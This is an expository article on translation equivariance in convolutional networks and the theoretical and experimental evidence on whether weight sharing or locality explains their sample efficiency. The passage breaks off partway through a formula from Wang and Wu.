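# Why convolutional networks generalise well: translation equivariance as an explanation and the evidence for it

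## What are convolution, equivariance and invariance?

A convolutional neural network processes an image by applying the same small sets of weights at every position. Such networks were the standard tool of computer vision through most of the 2010s and remain in wide use. Like any neural network, a convolutional one is a function with many adjustable weights, arranged in layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies numbers from the layer below by its weights, adds the products and a constant called a bias, and passes the total through a simple nonlinear function. The most common one, ReLU, turns negative totals into zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Training adjusts the weights until the network's answers match the labels on a set of example images.

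Convolutional networks learn to recognise images from far fewer examples than fully connected networks, in which every unit takes input from the whole layer below. The usual explanation is translation equivariance, which means that when the input shifts, the network's internal responses shift with it. A pattern learned in one place can therefore be detected anywhere in the image. Convolutional networks also differ from fully connected ones in other ways that could explain the advantage, and distinguishing between these explanations requires exact definitions.

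### The convolutional layer

A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels is a grid of numbers with three channels, for red, green and blue. A filter is the small set of weights that a convolutional layer applies at each position. On this image a 3×3 filter has 27 weights, nine per channel. At each position, the layer multiplies each weight by the corresponding number in a 3×3 patch of the image, adds up the 27 products and the bias, and applies a nonlinear function. The result is the filter's response at that position, and the grid of responses from all positions is the filter's feature map. A layer with 64 filters produces 64 feature maps, which become the 64 input channels of the next layer.

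According to Weiler's *Convolutional networks & translation equivariance*, a convolutional layer usually differs from a fully connected one in two ways. One is locality, which means that each unit takes input from only a small neighbourhood of the layer below. The other is weight sharing, which means that the layer uses the same filter at every position. Nearly every convolutional network has both, but a designer can choose either without the other.

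The receptive field of a unit is the part of the input image that can affect it. In the first layer, this is the 3×3 patch under the filter. A unit in a second 3×3 layer takes input from nine neighbouring first-layer units, whose patches overlap, so its receptive field is 5×5. Padding is a border of extra values, usually zeros, that lets the filter be centred on edge pixels and keeps the feature map as large as the input. Stride is the step between the positions at which a layer computes outputs, so a stride above one skips positions. Pooling replaces the responses in a region, or across a whole map, with their average or maximum.

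Le Cun, Boser and colleagues (1989), in *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network*, trained one of the first convolutional networks to read digits from American zip codes. Each digit filled at most 16×16 pixels in the middle of a 28×28 plane. Four 5×5 filters, applied without padding, produced four 24×24 feature maps, and averaging over 2×2 blocks reduced these to 12×12. A second convolutional layer produced twelve 8×8 maps, which averaging reduced to 4×4. Ten output units, one per digit, took all the 4×4 maps as input. The receptive field grows from 5×5 pixels in the first layer to 6×6, then 14×14, then 16×16, so a unit in the last pooled layer depends on an area as large as a whole digit. The network had 98,442 connections but only 2,578 independent parameters, because many connections shared the same weights.

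### An example by hand

One dimension is enough to see the main property. Take a signal of six pixels, numbered 0 to 5, and let it wrap around, so that the left neighbour of pixel 0 is pixel 5. Wrapping does away with borders, and the arithmetic comes out exact. Take a filter with two weights, 1 and −1, which subtracts from each pixel its left neighbour:

y(j) = x(j) − x(j − 1)

For the signal 0, 2, 5, 5, 1, 0, the response is 5 − 2 = 3 at position 2 and 1 − 5 = −4 at position 4. The filter is a crude edge detector whose response is positive where the signal rises and negative where it falls. We can now move the signal two places to the right and apply the same filter again.

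| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | 0 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Feature map | 0 | 2 | 3 | 0 | −4 | −1 |
| Signal, shifted by two | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Feature map of the shifted signal | −4 | −1 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 0 |

The last row is the second row moved two places to the right. The rise that produced a 3 at position 2 now produces a 3 at position 4.

This depends on every position having the same weights. If position 4 alone had the weights 1 and 1, it would add its left neighbour instead of subtracting it. The original signal would give 6 there, and the shifted signal would give 7 instead of the 3 that should have moved there, so a single unit with different weights is enough to break the pattern. A network with separate weights at each position could still learn to treat all positions alike, but it would have to learn this from the training images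 separately for each position.

### Equivariance and invariance

Write T for a shift of the input by some fixed amount. A function f is translation equivariant if

f(Tx) = T f(x)

for every input x and every shift T: shifting and then applying f gives the same result as applying f and then shifting. It is translation invariant if

f(Tx) = f(x),

so that the shift leaves no trace in the output. The feature map in the example is equivariant. A label such as "cat" ought to be invariant.

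Kondor and Trivedi (2018), in *On the Generalization of Equivariance and Convolution in Neural Networks*, give a definition that covers both equivariance and invariance. They require f(Tx) = T′f(x), where the operation T on the input can differ from the operation T′ on the output. When both are shifts, this is equivariance in the sense above. Invariance is the case where T′ leaves the output unchanged. The definition also covers rotations and the reordering of a list.

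That convolution is equivariant takes one line to prove. For a wrap-around signal x and a filter w, the convolution is

(w ∗ x)(j) = Σₖ w(k) x(j − k),

where the sum runs over the weights of the filter. (Most software reverses the order of the weights and still uses the name convolution. For weights that training will set anyway, the difference is one of labelling.) A shift by s places turns x into the signal Tx with (Tx)(j) = x(j − s). Then

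(w ∗ Tx)(j) = Σₖ w(k) x(j − k − s) = (w ∗ x)(j − s),

and the right-hand side is the original feature map shifted by s. Adding the same bias at every position does not disturb this, nor does applying the same nonlinear function at every position. Stacking layers does not either: if f and g are both equivariant, then g(f(Tx)) = g(Tf(x)) = Tg(f(x)). A convolutional network of any depth is therefore equivariant, provided that it wraps around at the borders and has a stride of one. Real networks seldom meet either condition exactly.

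A final global pooling step makes an equivariant network invariant. Pooling replaces each feature map with its average or maximum, which stays the same under a shift T because the shift only reorders the numbers in the map. So if p is global pooling and f is an equivariant network, p(f(Tx)) = p(Tf(x)) = p(f(x)). *VC dimensions of group convolutional neural networks* (2022) describes a series of convolutional layers followed by averaging as the standard way to build an invariant classifier.

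The six-pixel example also shows why the nonlinear function matters here. Its feature map averages 0, as it would for any signal, because each pixel is added once and subtracted once. In general, the average of a plain convolution is the sum of the weights times the average brightness of the signal, which is a poor basis for recognising anything. Applying ReLU before averaging changes the map to 0, 2, 3, 0, 0, 0, which has an average of 5/6. This average measures how much the signal rises, regardless of where, so it is the same for the shifted signal.

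The zip-code network of Le Cun and colleagues did not use global pooling. Its ten output units had separate weights for each of the sixteen positions in the final 4×4 maps, so the design did not guarantee the same output when a digit moved. Except at the borders, its convolutional layers were equivariant in the sense of the proof, and its local averaging reduced the effect of small shifts. To be fully invariant, the network would have had to learn the rest in training.

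### The converse

Weight sharing makes a convolutional layer equivariant, meaning that it commutes with shifts. Convolutions are the only linear maps with this property.

The proof for the wrap-around signal is short. Let e be the signal with a 1 at position 0 and zeros elsewhere, and let S be the shift by one place, so that Sᵏe has its 1 at position k. Any signal x is a sum of such spikes, x = Σₖ x(k) Sᵏe. If L is linear and commutes with shifts, then

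L(x) = Σₖ x(k) L(Sᵏe) = Σₖ x(k) SᵏL(e).

Let w = L(e) be the layer's response to the single spike e. At position j the sum is Σₖ x(k) w(j − k), which is the convolution of x with w. The layer's response to a spike at one position therefore determines its response to every input.

This statement requires linearity. Peyré (2026), in *From MLP universality to ConvNet Universality*, lists equivariant maps that are not convolutions, such as squaring each pixel or multiplying each pixel by its neighbour. But any equivariant map, linear or not, is determined by any one of its output coordinates, because the output at position j equals the output at position 0 after the input is shifted back by j places. Peyré uses this to extend a classical theorem to convolutional networks. By that theorem, a fully connected network with one sufficiently wide hidden layer can approximate any continuous function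 on a bounded, closed set of inputs. If such a network approximates one output coordinate, weight sharing can copy the computation to every other position, which gives a convolutional network that approximates the whole equivariant map. For wrap-around signals, and with filters as long as the signal, restricting a network to convolutional layers therefore excludes no continuous equivariant function.

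Kondor and Trivedi prove a general form of this result, in which any compact group can take the place of shifts. A group is a collection of transformations that can be combined and undone, and compactness is a condition that finite groups and rotations both satisfy. Under some natural constraints, a feed-forward network is equivariant to the group's action if and only if each of its layers computes a generalised convolution for that group. Shifts of a wrap-around grid form a finite group, so the theorem covers them directly. Shifts of an infinite plane do not form a compact group, but Kondor and Trivedi note that their analysis covers them with small modifications.

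Weiler proves that equivariance also requires the same bias and the same nonlinear function at every position, and pooling regions of the same shape. It does not require small filters, since w in the proof above may be as long as the signal. Weiler points out that locality is an independent design choice that does not follow from any symmetry argument. Translation equivariance therefore cannot explain any advantage that convolutional networks get from small filters.

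### What each restriction saves

Local connections and shared weights greatly reduce the number of weights in a layer. Suppose a layer turns a 32×32 image with three channels into 64 feature maps of the same size, and has no biases. A convolutional layer with 64 filters of 3×3×3 weights has 1,728 weights. A locally connected layer also connects each unit to a 3×3 patch, but uses separate weights at each of the 1,024 positions, for a total of 1,769,472. A fully connected layer connects each of the 65,536 output units to all 3,072 input numbers, which takes 201,326,592 weights.

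| Layer | Locality | Weight sharing | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | yes | yes | 1,728 |
| Locally connected | yes | no | 1,769,472 |
| Fully connected | no | no | 201,326,592 |

Locality cuts the number of weights by a factor of about 114, and weight sharing cuts it by a further 1,024. (The middle figure in the table includes weights of border units that only multiply padding.) The table leaves out a layer with weight sharing but no locality. If each of the 64 filters is the full size of the image and the image wraps around, that layer has 196,608 weights. It is exactly as equivariant as the convolutional layer but has more than a hundred times as many weights.

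The three layers in the table are also nested. Every convolutional layer is a locally connected layer whose weights repeat, and every locally connected layer is a fully connected layer in which most weights are zero. So a fully connected network of matching size can compute anything the convolutional network can. If it does worse on new images, the reason must be which function it learns out of the many that fit the training images. A learner's inductive bias is whatever leads it to learn some of these functions rather than others. According to the equivariance explanation, the useful part of a convolutional network's inductive bias comes from its translation equivariance.

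### Two kinds of success on new images

The proof of invariance is not enough to explain why convolutional networks generalise well, because "doing well on new images" can mean two different things.

Suppose every digit in the training set is in the middle of its image, and the test set contains digits in the corners. Extrapolation across positions is accuracy on objects at positions where they never appeared in training, such as these corner digits. An equivariant network with global pooling does not have to learn to extrapolate in this way. Whatever its weights are, it gives the same output for a digit in the corner as for the same digit in the middle, as long as the digit stays clear of the borders.

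Generalisation here means accuracy on new images from the same source as the training images, in this case centred digits in other people's handwriting. The proof does not guarantee this accuracy, because a perfectly invariant network that misclassifies a sloppy 7 as a 1 will do so wherever the 7 appears in the image.

Getting from the first achievement to the second requires a further premise about images, that the patterns worth detecting appear in many places even when the objects themselves do not move. Le Cun and colleagues supplied such a premise in 1989 when they argued that a feature detector useful in one part of an image is likely to be useful in others, partly because the distinguishing features of a distorted character may sit slightly away from their usual positions. With weight sharing, strokes anywhere in any training image help to train the same few weights. How many examples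 this saves is a statistical question that cannot be settled by the algebra above.

### From the neocognitron to the strong form

Kunihiko Fukushima's earlier network, the cognitron, treated the same pattern in two places as two patterns. In *Neocognitron*, Fukushima (1980) set out to fix this with a design based on Hubel and Wiesel's model of the visual cortex, in which cells at higher stages respond to more complicated features and are less sensitive to position. The neocognitron alternates layers of "S-cells" and "C-cells". S-cells detect features and are arranged in planes. All the cells in a plane have the same input connections, shifted to different positions. Fukushima observed that if a pattern moves, another S-cell in the same plane responds in place of the first. This is equivariance, although he did not call it that. C-cells respond when at least one S-cell in a small area is active,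 so they tolerate small shifts, much as pooling does. In the last layer, each plane has only one C-cell, whose receptive field covers the whole input.

The network learned without labels. Each time a pattern appeared, the training procedure picked at most one strongly responding S-cell from each plane, strengthened its connections, and made the same change to every other cell in that plane. Fukushima wanted the network to recognise patterns regardless of position, and reported that in simulations its final responses did not depend on position. He was not yet asking whether the same design would also need fewer examples.

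*Generalization and Network Design Strategies*, a 1989 paper by Yann LeCun, examined how a network's design affects its generalisation. LeCun compared small networks on 480 images of digits, using 320 for training and 160 for testing. All the networks fitted the training images perfectly, but their test results differed. A fully connected network with one hidden layer classified 87.0% of the test digits correctly, and a network with two locally connected hidden layers classified 88.5% correctly. Sharing weights in the first of those two layers raised the figure to 94.0%, and sharing them in both raised it to 98.4%. LeCun interpreted the results to mean that fewer free parameters improve generalisation. He and his colleagues then designed their zip-code network on the principle of minimising free parameters without reducing the network's computational power too much.

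The numbers fit that reading less well than they seem to. The locally connected network had 1,226 weights to the fully connected network's 3,214, but its error rate was only a point and a half lower. The best convolutional network had 1,060 weights, not many fewer than the locally connected one, yet the error rate fell from 11.5% to 1.6%. The main change in that second step was weight sharing, though the convolutional networks also had more feature maps, so weight sharing may not explain all of the improvement. The data also favoured weight sharing. The 480 images came from 120 drawings, each in four horizontal positions, so with a random split nearly every test digit must have been a shifted copy of a drawing in the training set, and the test largely measured how well the networks coped with shifts.

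Martin and Pittman's *Recognizing Hand-Printed Letters and Digits* reported a contrary result in the same conference volume as the zip-code network. They deliberately chose a task in which position hardly varied, using characters already cut out and scaled to a standard size. On digits from bank cheques, they compared a globally connected network with 62,210 free parameters to a network with local receptive fields and shared weights, which had 4,857. The smaller network generalised only slightly better, and mostly when training sets were small. Such a small gain from a thirteenfold cut in parameters is awkward for the view that parameter counts explain generalisation. It is less of a problem for the equivariance explanation, because equivariance should matter most where positions vary, but it suggests that the size of the benefit depends on the images and the size of the training set.

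Later authors mostly dropped the argument from parameter counting and kept the one from symmetry. Kondor and Trivedi open their paper by attributing the success of convolutional networks at image recognition to translation equivariance. This is the strong form of the explanation, in which equivariance is the main reason these networks generalise, and locality, pooling and the small number of weights are secondary. If this is right, a network that keeps locality but gives up weight sharing should lose most of the advantage, and a network that acquires equivariance in some other way should regain most of it. But even Kondor and Trivedi credit convolution with a second role. Together with pooling, it gives units receptive fields that are connected patches of the image and grow from layer to layer, so the network can detect structure at several scales. A network with image-sized filters could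 be fully equivariant but would lack these receptive fields.

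## Why should equivariance help a network generalise, and by how much?

The statistical argument for equivariance has three steps and begins by counting images. If images have d positions and wrap around at the edges, each has up to d shifted copies, whose labels a classifier has to learn from examples.

1. The correct label does not depend on position. If f* is the function that gives every image its correct label, then f*(Tx) = f*(x) for every shift T.
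2. A network of equivariant layers that ends in global pooling gives the same output for all d copies of an image. Once it has the right answer for one of them, it has the right answer for all.
3. New images show objects in every position, so the other copies are images that the network will meet. A network without the symmetry would need examples of them too.

On this reasoning, each example is as useful as d examples, so the sample complexity (the number of training examples needed to reach a given error) should fall by a factor of up to d. *Learning with Group Invariant Features* (2015) attributes the reduction to drawing the training points from a smaller "core set" of images.

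Assuming that position is irrelevant reduces the number of labels a learner needs by at most a factor equal to the number of possible shifts. For example, there are 64 black-and-white signals of six pixels, but only 14 if shifted copies count as one. A learner needs all 64 labels to be sure of every answer if it assumes nothing about them, but only 14 if it can correctly assume that position is irrelevant. The saving is a factor of 4.6 rather than six because some signals, such as the all-black one, have fewer than six different copies. With 20 pixels, the count drops from 1,048,576 to 52,488, a factor of almost exactly 20. But 52,488 labels is still a lot for such short signals, and each further pixel nearly doubles the number.

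### What the argument assumes

The symmetry has to be exact, but some labels depend on position. The same small stroke is a comma on the line and an apostrophe above it. In real photographs, a shift also pushes part of the scene out of the frame and brings in new background.

Objects also have to appear equally often at every position. If every digit sits in the middle of its image, both in training and in use, the labels of off-centre copies don't help a network, because it never has to classify such copies. Martin and Pittman used cheque digits that came close to this case, and the small benefit they measured fits the argument.

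Finally, the model has to be invariant in practice. Borders and strides can prevent this, and so can a last layer used without global pooling, as in the zip-code network.

All of this concerns shifts of the whole image, whereas the original defence of weight sharing by Le Cun and colleagues was about parts that move independently.

### The part of a predictor that only adds error

Elesedy and Zaidi (2021), in *Provably Strict Generalisation Benefit for Equivariant Models*, turned the argument into an exact statement about test error. Take any predictor f, invariant or not, and average its outputs over all shifts of the input. The average, f̄, is invariant. The remainder, f⊥ = f − f̄, sums to zero over the d copies of any image. If f* is invariant and shifted images are as likely as the originals, the expected squared error splits in two:

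E[(f* − f)²] = E[(f* − f̄)²] + E[(f⊥)²]

There is no cross term, because f* − f̄ has the same value on all d copies of an image and f⊥ sums to zero over them. The last term is never negative and is zero only if f is already invariant, so under these assumptions any variation in a predictor's output across positions adds to its error.

This applies to every predictor, including deep networks, and gives a reason for the common practice of averaging a network's outputs over altered copies of a test image. It does not determine the size of the last term. A fully connected network that had learned from its training images to treat all positions alike would have a small remainder, so building in the symmetry would improve it little.

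### A linear example

For linear predictors, Elesedy and Zaidi calculated the remainder exactly. Suppose there are 100 inputs, each drawn independently from a Gaussian with variance one, and the target is a weighted sum of them plus noise of variance one. If the target is invariant under wrap-around shifts, all 100 weights must be equal. A learner fits its weights to 300 examples by least squares, choosing the weights that minimise the total squared error on those examples.

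With n examples and d inputs, where n > d + 1, each fitted weight has an expected squared error of 1/(n − d − 1), which here is 1/199. The sum of these errors over all the weights is the excess error, the part of the test error not caused by label noise.

| Model | Weights fitted | Excess error |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 100 | 100/199 ≈ 0.503 |
| Unrestricted, then averaged over shifts | 100 | 1/199 ≈ 0.0050 |
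| Invariant from the start | 1 | 1/298 ≈ 0.0034 |

Averaging removes 99/199, or 1/199 for each of the 99 directions in which the weights can differ from one another. The invariant model fits only one weight, on the sum of the inputs, so the formula gives 1/(300 − 1 − 1). The averaged model does slightly worse than this because its first fit had to estimate 99 more quantities from the same examples.

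The unrestricted model would need n = 29,901 examples to match the invariant one, which we find by setting 100/(n − 101) equal to 1/298. This is almost exactly 100 times as many examples as the invariant model uses, and 100, the number of shifts, is the factor expected from the counting argument.

The benefit remains when data is scarce. When there are fewer examples than input dimensions, Elesedy and Zaidi find a gap even with noiseless labels, and the gap grows without limit as the two numbers approach each other.

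A linear model is too simple for images, however. Its invariant version, like the average of a plain convolution, measures only total brightness, so although the error in the example falls a lot, what remains to be learned is trivial. The equivariant version is a little closer to a convolutional layer. Suppose the target turns the 100 inputs into 100 outputs by convolving them with an unknown filter as long as the signal. An unrestricted linear map has 10,000 weights and an excess error of 10,000/199, summed over the outputs. Only 100 of its dimensions are equivariant, so averaging removes 9,900/199 of the error and leaves 100/199. This is again a hundredfold reduction, and the model now has to learn a real filter, but without a nonlinear function such a layer still cannot tell one object from another.

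### Savings beyond linear models

The simplest nonlinear functions use products of pixels. 100 pixels have 5,050 pairwise products, counting squares. An invariant function can use these products only in sums over all positions, such as the sum of every pixel times its right-hand neighbour. There are 51 such sums, one for each distance from 0 to 50, so the number of quantities to learn falls by a factor of 99. Unlike total brightness, these sums carry some information about patterns, such as whether neighbouring pixels tend to be alike.

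Bietti, Venturi and Bruna (2021), in *On the Sample Complexity of Learning under Invariance and Geometric Stability*, made a count of this kind for polynomials of every degree and applied it to kernel methods. A kernel measures the similarity between two inputs, and a kernel method predicts the label of a new input from its similarities to the training inputs. Averaging the similarity over all shifts of one input makes the kernel invariant. If the inputs are spread uniformly over a sphere and the target is exactly invariant, the invariant kernel has the same error bound as the ordinary kernel would have with a training set larger by some factor. As the number of examples grows, this factor approaches the size of the symmetry group, which is d for shifts of a signal with d pixels. *The Exact Sample Complexity Gain from Invariances for Kernel Regression* (2023) extends the result to inputs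 on more general curved spaces. Finite groups again multiply the effective number of examples by their size, and continuous groups can also lower the dimension of the problem.

Mei, Misiakiewicz and Montanari (2021), in *Learning with invariances in random features and kernel models*, found the same factor when the number of pixels, d, grows with the number of examples. To learn an invariant polynomial of degree ℓ, an ordinary kernel method needs many more than d^ℓ examples, and an invariant one needs many more than d^(ℓ−1). For a polynomial of degree two on 1,000 pixels, these thresholds are a million and a thousand. The same saving applies to the number of hidden units in a network whose first layer keeps its random starting weights. The analysis uses filters as long as the signal, so none of the saving comes from locality.

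Mei and colleagues also warn against deriving the factor from the number of copies. Their counterexample is a signal with only d non-zero frequency components, sampled so finely that it has unlimited shifts. Counting copies predicts an unlimited saving, but the actual saving is d. Counting functions is more reliable, because invariance helps by leaving fewer independent functions to choose between, as in the drop from 5,050 products to 51 sums.

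Mei and colleagues also compare other ways to use the symmetry. Training an ordinary kernel method on all shifted copies of the training set is mathematically equivalent to using the invariant kernel, so data augmentation brings the full saving. Averaging the outputs of an ordinary kernel method after training brings no significant improvement, whereas in the linear example, averaging after the fit removed 99% of the excess error. The results seem to differ because the errors have different sources. In the linear example, the unrestricted fit was noisy, and nearly all of the noise ended up in the remainder. In the setting of Mei and colleagues, an ordinary kernel method with too few examples fails to learn the more complicated parts of the target, so averaging its outputs cannot recover them.

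For images, d runs into the thousands, but how much a saving of a factor d lowers the error depends on how hard the remaining problem is. Bietti and colleagues consider a learner that knows only that the target is invariant and does not change abruptly as the input changes. The error then shrinks in proportion to n raised to the power −2/(d + 1), where n is the number of examples, and no method can improve on this rate under the same assumptions. For a signal of 1,024 pixels, symmetry has the same effect as multiplying the number of examples by 1,024, which lowers the error by only about 1.3%. Learning such a target well would require a far larger gain, and Bietti and colleagues suggest that the rest may come from local connections, a hierarchy of layers or the learning of features.

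### Bounds that separate the ingredients

Behboodi and Cesa (2024), in *On the Sample Complexity of One Hidden Layer Networks*, examined equivariance, weight sharing and locality in turn. Their network has one convolutional layer, a nonlinear function, a pooling step and a final layer of weights. They bound the gap between its error on new data and its error on the training data. For average pooling and a function such as ReLU, the main term of the bound is

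2bM₁M₂ / √m

where m is the number of training examples, b limits the size of the inputs, and M₁ and M₂ limit the size of the final weights and of the filters. Neither the number of pixels nor the number of filters appears in it.

Behboodi and Cesa next replaced convolution with other ways of reusing the same number of weights, including patterns that are not equivariant. Some patterns give a worse bound, but the bound is exactly the same as for convolution if the vectors that define the pattern are at right angles to one another and have length one. So the guarantee here comes from sharing weights in a suitable way, whether or not the network is equivariant to shifts. Behboodi and Cesa point out that this is because their analysis assumes no symmetry in the data, so matching the architecture to the data's symmetry does not improve the bound.

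Locality tightens the bound further, by a factor of √(k/n), where k is the number of patches that contain a given pixel and n is the number of positions. For a 3×3 filter on a 32×32 image whose edges wrap around, each pixel lies in nine patches, so the factor is √(9/1,024), or about 0.09.

These results are upper bounds, which limit how high a network's error can be but do not rank architectures. If one network's error is guaranteed to be below 30% and another's below 10%, the first may still have the lower error. Elesedy and Zaidi make the same objection to earlier theory about invariant models. They add that ordinary training might favour nearly invariant solutions whatever the architecture, in which case a better bound for the invariant model would correspond to no real advantage. The comparison also holds M₁ and M₂ fixed, although training may settle on weights of different sizes in different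 architectures. Proving that one architecture needs more data than another requires a lower bound on the error of the worse one.

Another difficulty is that a small gap does not always mean good generalisation, as experiments by Behboodi and Cesa show. They used rotations and reflections instead of shifts, on altered versions of two standard image collections, and their bound tracked the measured gap well. But networks restricted to coarse, low-frequency filters tended to have small gaps because they fitted even the training data poorly, and they were less accurate on new images. For deeper networks the bound also grows with the number of positions, and Behboodi and Cesa expect it to give little information about how such networks perform.

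### Finding the function, and memorising the labels

Even if the examples are enough to single out the right function, a learner still has to find it. Kiani, Le and colleagues (2024), in *On the hardness of learning under symmetries*, asked whether symmetry makes this search easy for gradient descent, the usual training method, which repeatedly adjusts each weight in the direction that reduces the error. In their analysis, the learner can find out only approximately how strongly the labels correlate with any function it chooses. With squared error, gradient descent needs only these correlations, one for each weight at each step.

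Earlier work had shown that some small fully connected networks are exponentially hard to learn in this way. Kiani and colleagues proved the same for networks with one convolutional layer and global averaging. For Gaussian inputs with n pixels, and with the number of filters proportional to n, the learner needs either a number of questions that grows exponentially in some power of n, or at least one answer of exponentially fine precision. Symmetry divides the number of questions by the square of the group's size, but for shifts that is only n², which barely slows the exponential growth. To learn an arbitrary shift-invariant labelling of black-and-white signals with n pixels, a learner needs on the order of 2ⁿ/n questions, about as many as there are signals when shifted copies count as one, as in the earlier six-pixel example.

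In a small experiment, they also trained a convolutional network on 500 signals of 50 pixels, labelled by one of the hard functions. The network had three convolutional layers, followed by global pooling and two more layers. It fitted the training set but failed on new signals, even though it matched the symmetry of the task exactly and had more than enough weights.

These are worst cases on random inputs. Photographs are not random noise, and their labels do not come from functions chosen to be hard, so the theorem does not imply that convolutional networks will fail on them. It does show that matching the network's symmetry to the task's is not enough to make learning feasible, so this match alone cannot explain the networks' success. Natural images must have some further structure that training can exploit.

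Invariance does not prevent memorisation either. Dirksen, Finke and Geuchen (2026), in *Memorization Capacity of Invariant Convolutional Neural Nets*, asked how large a translation-invariant network has to be to fit a given set of images in two classes perfectly. The network cannot tell shifted copies of an image apart, so they must have the same label and count as one image. Dirksen and colleagues measure the distance between two images at the shift that brings them closest together, and cover each class with groups of images that are close by this measure. The groups are small near the boundary between the classes and larger far from it. The size of network that suffices depends on the number of groups and the geometry of the classes, not directly on the number of images.

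When the classes are well separated, a few large groups may be enough. When the labels are random, the groups may shrink to single images, but the construction still works as long as no image and its shifted copy have opposite labels. A large enough invariant network can therefore memorise arbitrary labels for any images that are not copies of one another. The result gives only a sufficient size, so it does not show that an invariant network needs fewer weights than a fully connected one, and it does not predict how the network will perform on new images. It does show that invariance alone cannot explain why a network that could have memorised its training set learned something more useful.

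### Tests where the symmetry is exact or the positions are new

The general argument should work best where its assumptions hold, as they do in some areas of physics. In lattice field theory, physicists represent fields by their values at the points of a grid, and the same laws apply at every point. *Generalization capabilities of translationally equivariant neural networks* (2021) compares equivariant and non-equivariant networks on several regression and classification tasks for a complex scalar field, which has one complex number at each point of a two-dimensional grid. It also searches systematically for good architectures of both kinds, which guards against comparing a carefully tuned equivariant network with a weak non-equivariant one.

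In most of the tasks, the best equivariant networks did significantly better. They also did better on physical parameters outside the training range and on grids of other sizes. This is good evidence that equivariance helps when the symmetry is exact, but weaker evidence that it helps with photographs, where objects are cut off at the borders and photographers tend to centre them.

Testing a network on shapes in positions it was not trained on is a more direct check of what invariance guarantees. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (Birchfield, 2026), a set of lecture notes written with an AI model, includes a small demonstration with 16×16 images of either a plus sign or a circle. The shape is near the centre in the training images and near the corners in the test images. A fully connected network and a convolutional network both classified every training image correctly. On the test images,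 the convolutional network scored 100% and the fully connected network scored 73.3%.

Birchfield attributes the convolutional network's perfect score to the global max pooling at its end. The fully connected network had evidently learned something that carried over to the corners, since it beat the 50% expected from guessing. The notes understate this by calling its result little better than a coin flip. The convolutional network's score is close to what the algebra of equivariance and pooling requires, so the test confirms extrapolation across positions but provides little evidence about how many examples a network needs when the positions are familiar.

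In a further experiment in the same notes, Birchfield trained a convolutional network of the same design on only 12 images of plus signs and circles, with noise added to the pixels. It again classified every training image correctly but scored only 72.7% on 150 new images. Adding a penalty on large weights, which changes neither the images nor the network's symmetry, raised the score to 84.0%.

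## In theory, does the gain come from weight sharing or from locality?

Convolutional networks differ from fully connected ones in both locality and weight sharing, so a proof that convolutional networks need fewer examples does not by itself show which difference is responsible. Locally connected networks, which have locality but not weight sharing, help separate the two effects. They should need almost as many examples as fully connected networks if the strong form of the equivariance explanation is right, and almost as few as convolutional networks if the gain comes mainly from locality.

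Such a comparison requires lower bounds on the number of examples, which are hard to prove for neural networks.

### Why a proof has to fix the training algorithm

An unrestricted training algorithm could turn a fully connected network into a convolutional one by setting every connection that a convolutional network lacks to zero, keeping the remaining weights equal across positions, and training only those weights. The network would then need no more examples than a convolutional one. Li, Zhang and Arora (2020), in *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?*, conclude that a proof that convolutional networks need fewer examples has to restrict the training algorithm as well as the architecture, and they restrict it to methods in common use.

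Their proof relies on a symmetry of ordinary training. An image of d pixels is a point in a d-dimensional space. Rotating that space replaces each pixel with a weighted mixture of all the pixels, while preserving the distances between images. This is different from turning the picture round, and a photograph usually comes out looking like noise. Suppose we train one fully connected network on the original images and another on the rotated ones, with the same starting weights except that the second network's first-layer weights are rotated in the same way as the images. Each first-layer unit then computes the same total in both networks, so both make the same errors. Gradient descent therefore changes their weights in the same way, apart from the rotation, and the networks still match after every step.

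The starting weights are random draws from a Gaussian distribution, which is the same in all directions, so the rotated weights are as likely a starting point as the original ones. On average over random starts, a fully connected network of any depth or width therefore learns from scrambled images exactly as well as from intact ones. It cannot benefit from related pixels being next to each other. Convolutional networks do not have this symmetry, because a rotation would turn a 3×3 filter into one that covers the whole image.

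A toy task from Li and colleagues shows how the symmetry leads to a lower bound. Each signal has d pixels, all zero except one, which is either 1 or −1, and the label is the sign of that pixel. Because rotations make no difference, a trained network's prediction can depend only on the inner products between the new signal and the training signals, which rotations preserve. If the non-zero pixel is in a position that never appeared in training, all these products are zero, whatever the sign of the pixel. The prediction then can't depend on the sign, so it is wrong half the time. With fewer than d/2 examples, at least half of the positions are new, so the error is at least 25%.

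In this task, the whole gain comes from weight sharing. A convolutional network with a one-weight filter, followed by a sum over all positions, can learn the task from a single example. A locally connected network with separate one-pixel filters needs more than one example, because training changes each weight only when its pixel is non-zero.

### Two artificial targets

The main theorem of Li and colleagues concerns signals of 2d independent Gaussian pixels. The label depends on which half of the signal has the larger sum of squares:

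sign(x₁² + … + x_d² − x_{d+1}² − … − x_{2d}²)

A fully connected network trained by ordinary gradient descent needs on the order of d² examples to get below a certain fixed error. The number a two-layer convolutional network needs does not depend on d, because the network can square every pixel and pool the squares within each half, which leaves two output weights and a bias to learn.

The d² comes from counting rotations. Since training treats all rotated versions of the task alike, a network that can learn this label can learn any rotated version equally well. A rotation in d dimensions has d(d − 1)/2 free angles, or 4,950 when d is 100, and each training label supplies at most one bit of information about them.

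Li and colleagues also tried a similar task on 32×32 colour images, in which the label was whether the first colour channel had a larger sum of squares than the second. Convolutional networks consistently did better than fully connected ones with thousands of hidden units, both on random noise and on photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images.

The theorem does not cover Adam, a popular training method that adjusts the step size separately for each weight, because Adam does not treat all rotations alike. It does treat all orderings of the pixels alike, and for methods with this property Li and colleagues used a simple texture task. Two pixels of a wrap-around signal are white, and the network has to tell whether they are adjacent or have one black pixel between them. If the signal has d pixels, a fully connected network needs at least d/10 examples to reach 25% error,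 so at least 100 for a signal of 1,000 pixels. A convolutional network that fits nine training examples has at least a 99% chance of being a perfect classifier, however long the signal is.

Neither theorem separates weight sharing from locality, because both compare only convolutional networks with fully connected ones. In the main theorem, the convolutional network succeeds because it can make the same measurement, a squared pixel, at every position. This theorem is not about translation invariance, because shifting the signal by half its length swaps the two halves and reverses the label.

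Wang and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Inductive Biases in Deep Convolutional Networks*, added the locally connected network to the comparison. Their signals have 4d Gaussian pixels, and the target is a number instead of a class:

h(x) = (1/d) · (Σᵢ (x²_{2i−1} − x²_{2i})) · (Σᵢ (x²_{2d+2i−1} − x²_{2d+2i}))

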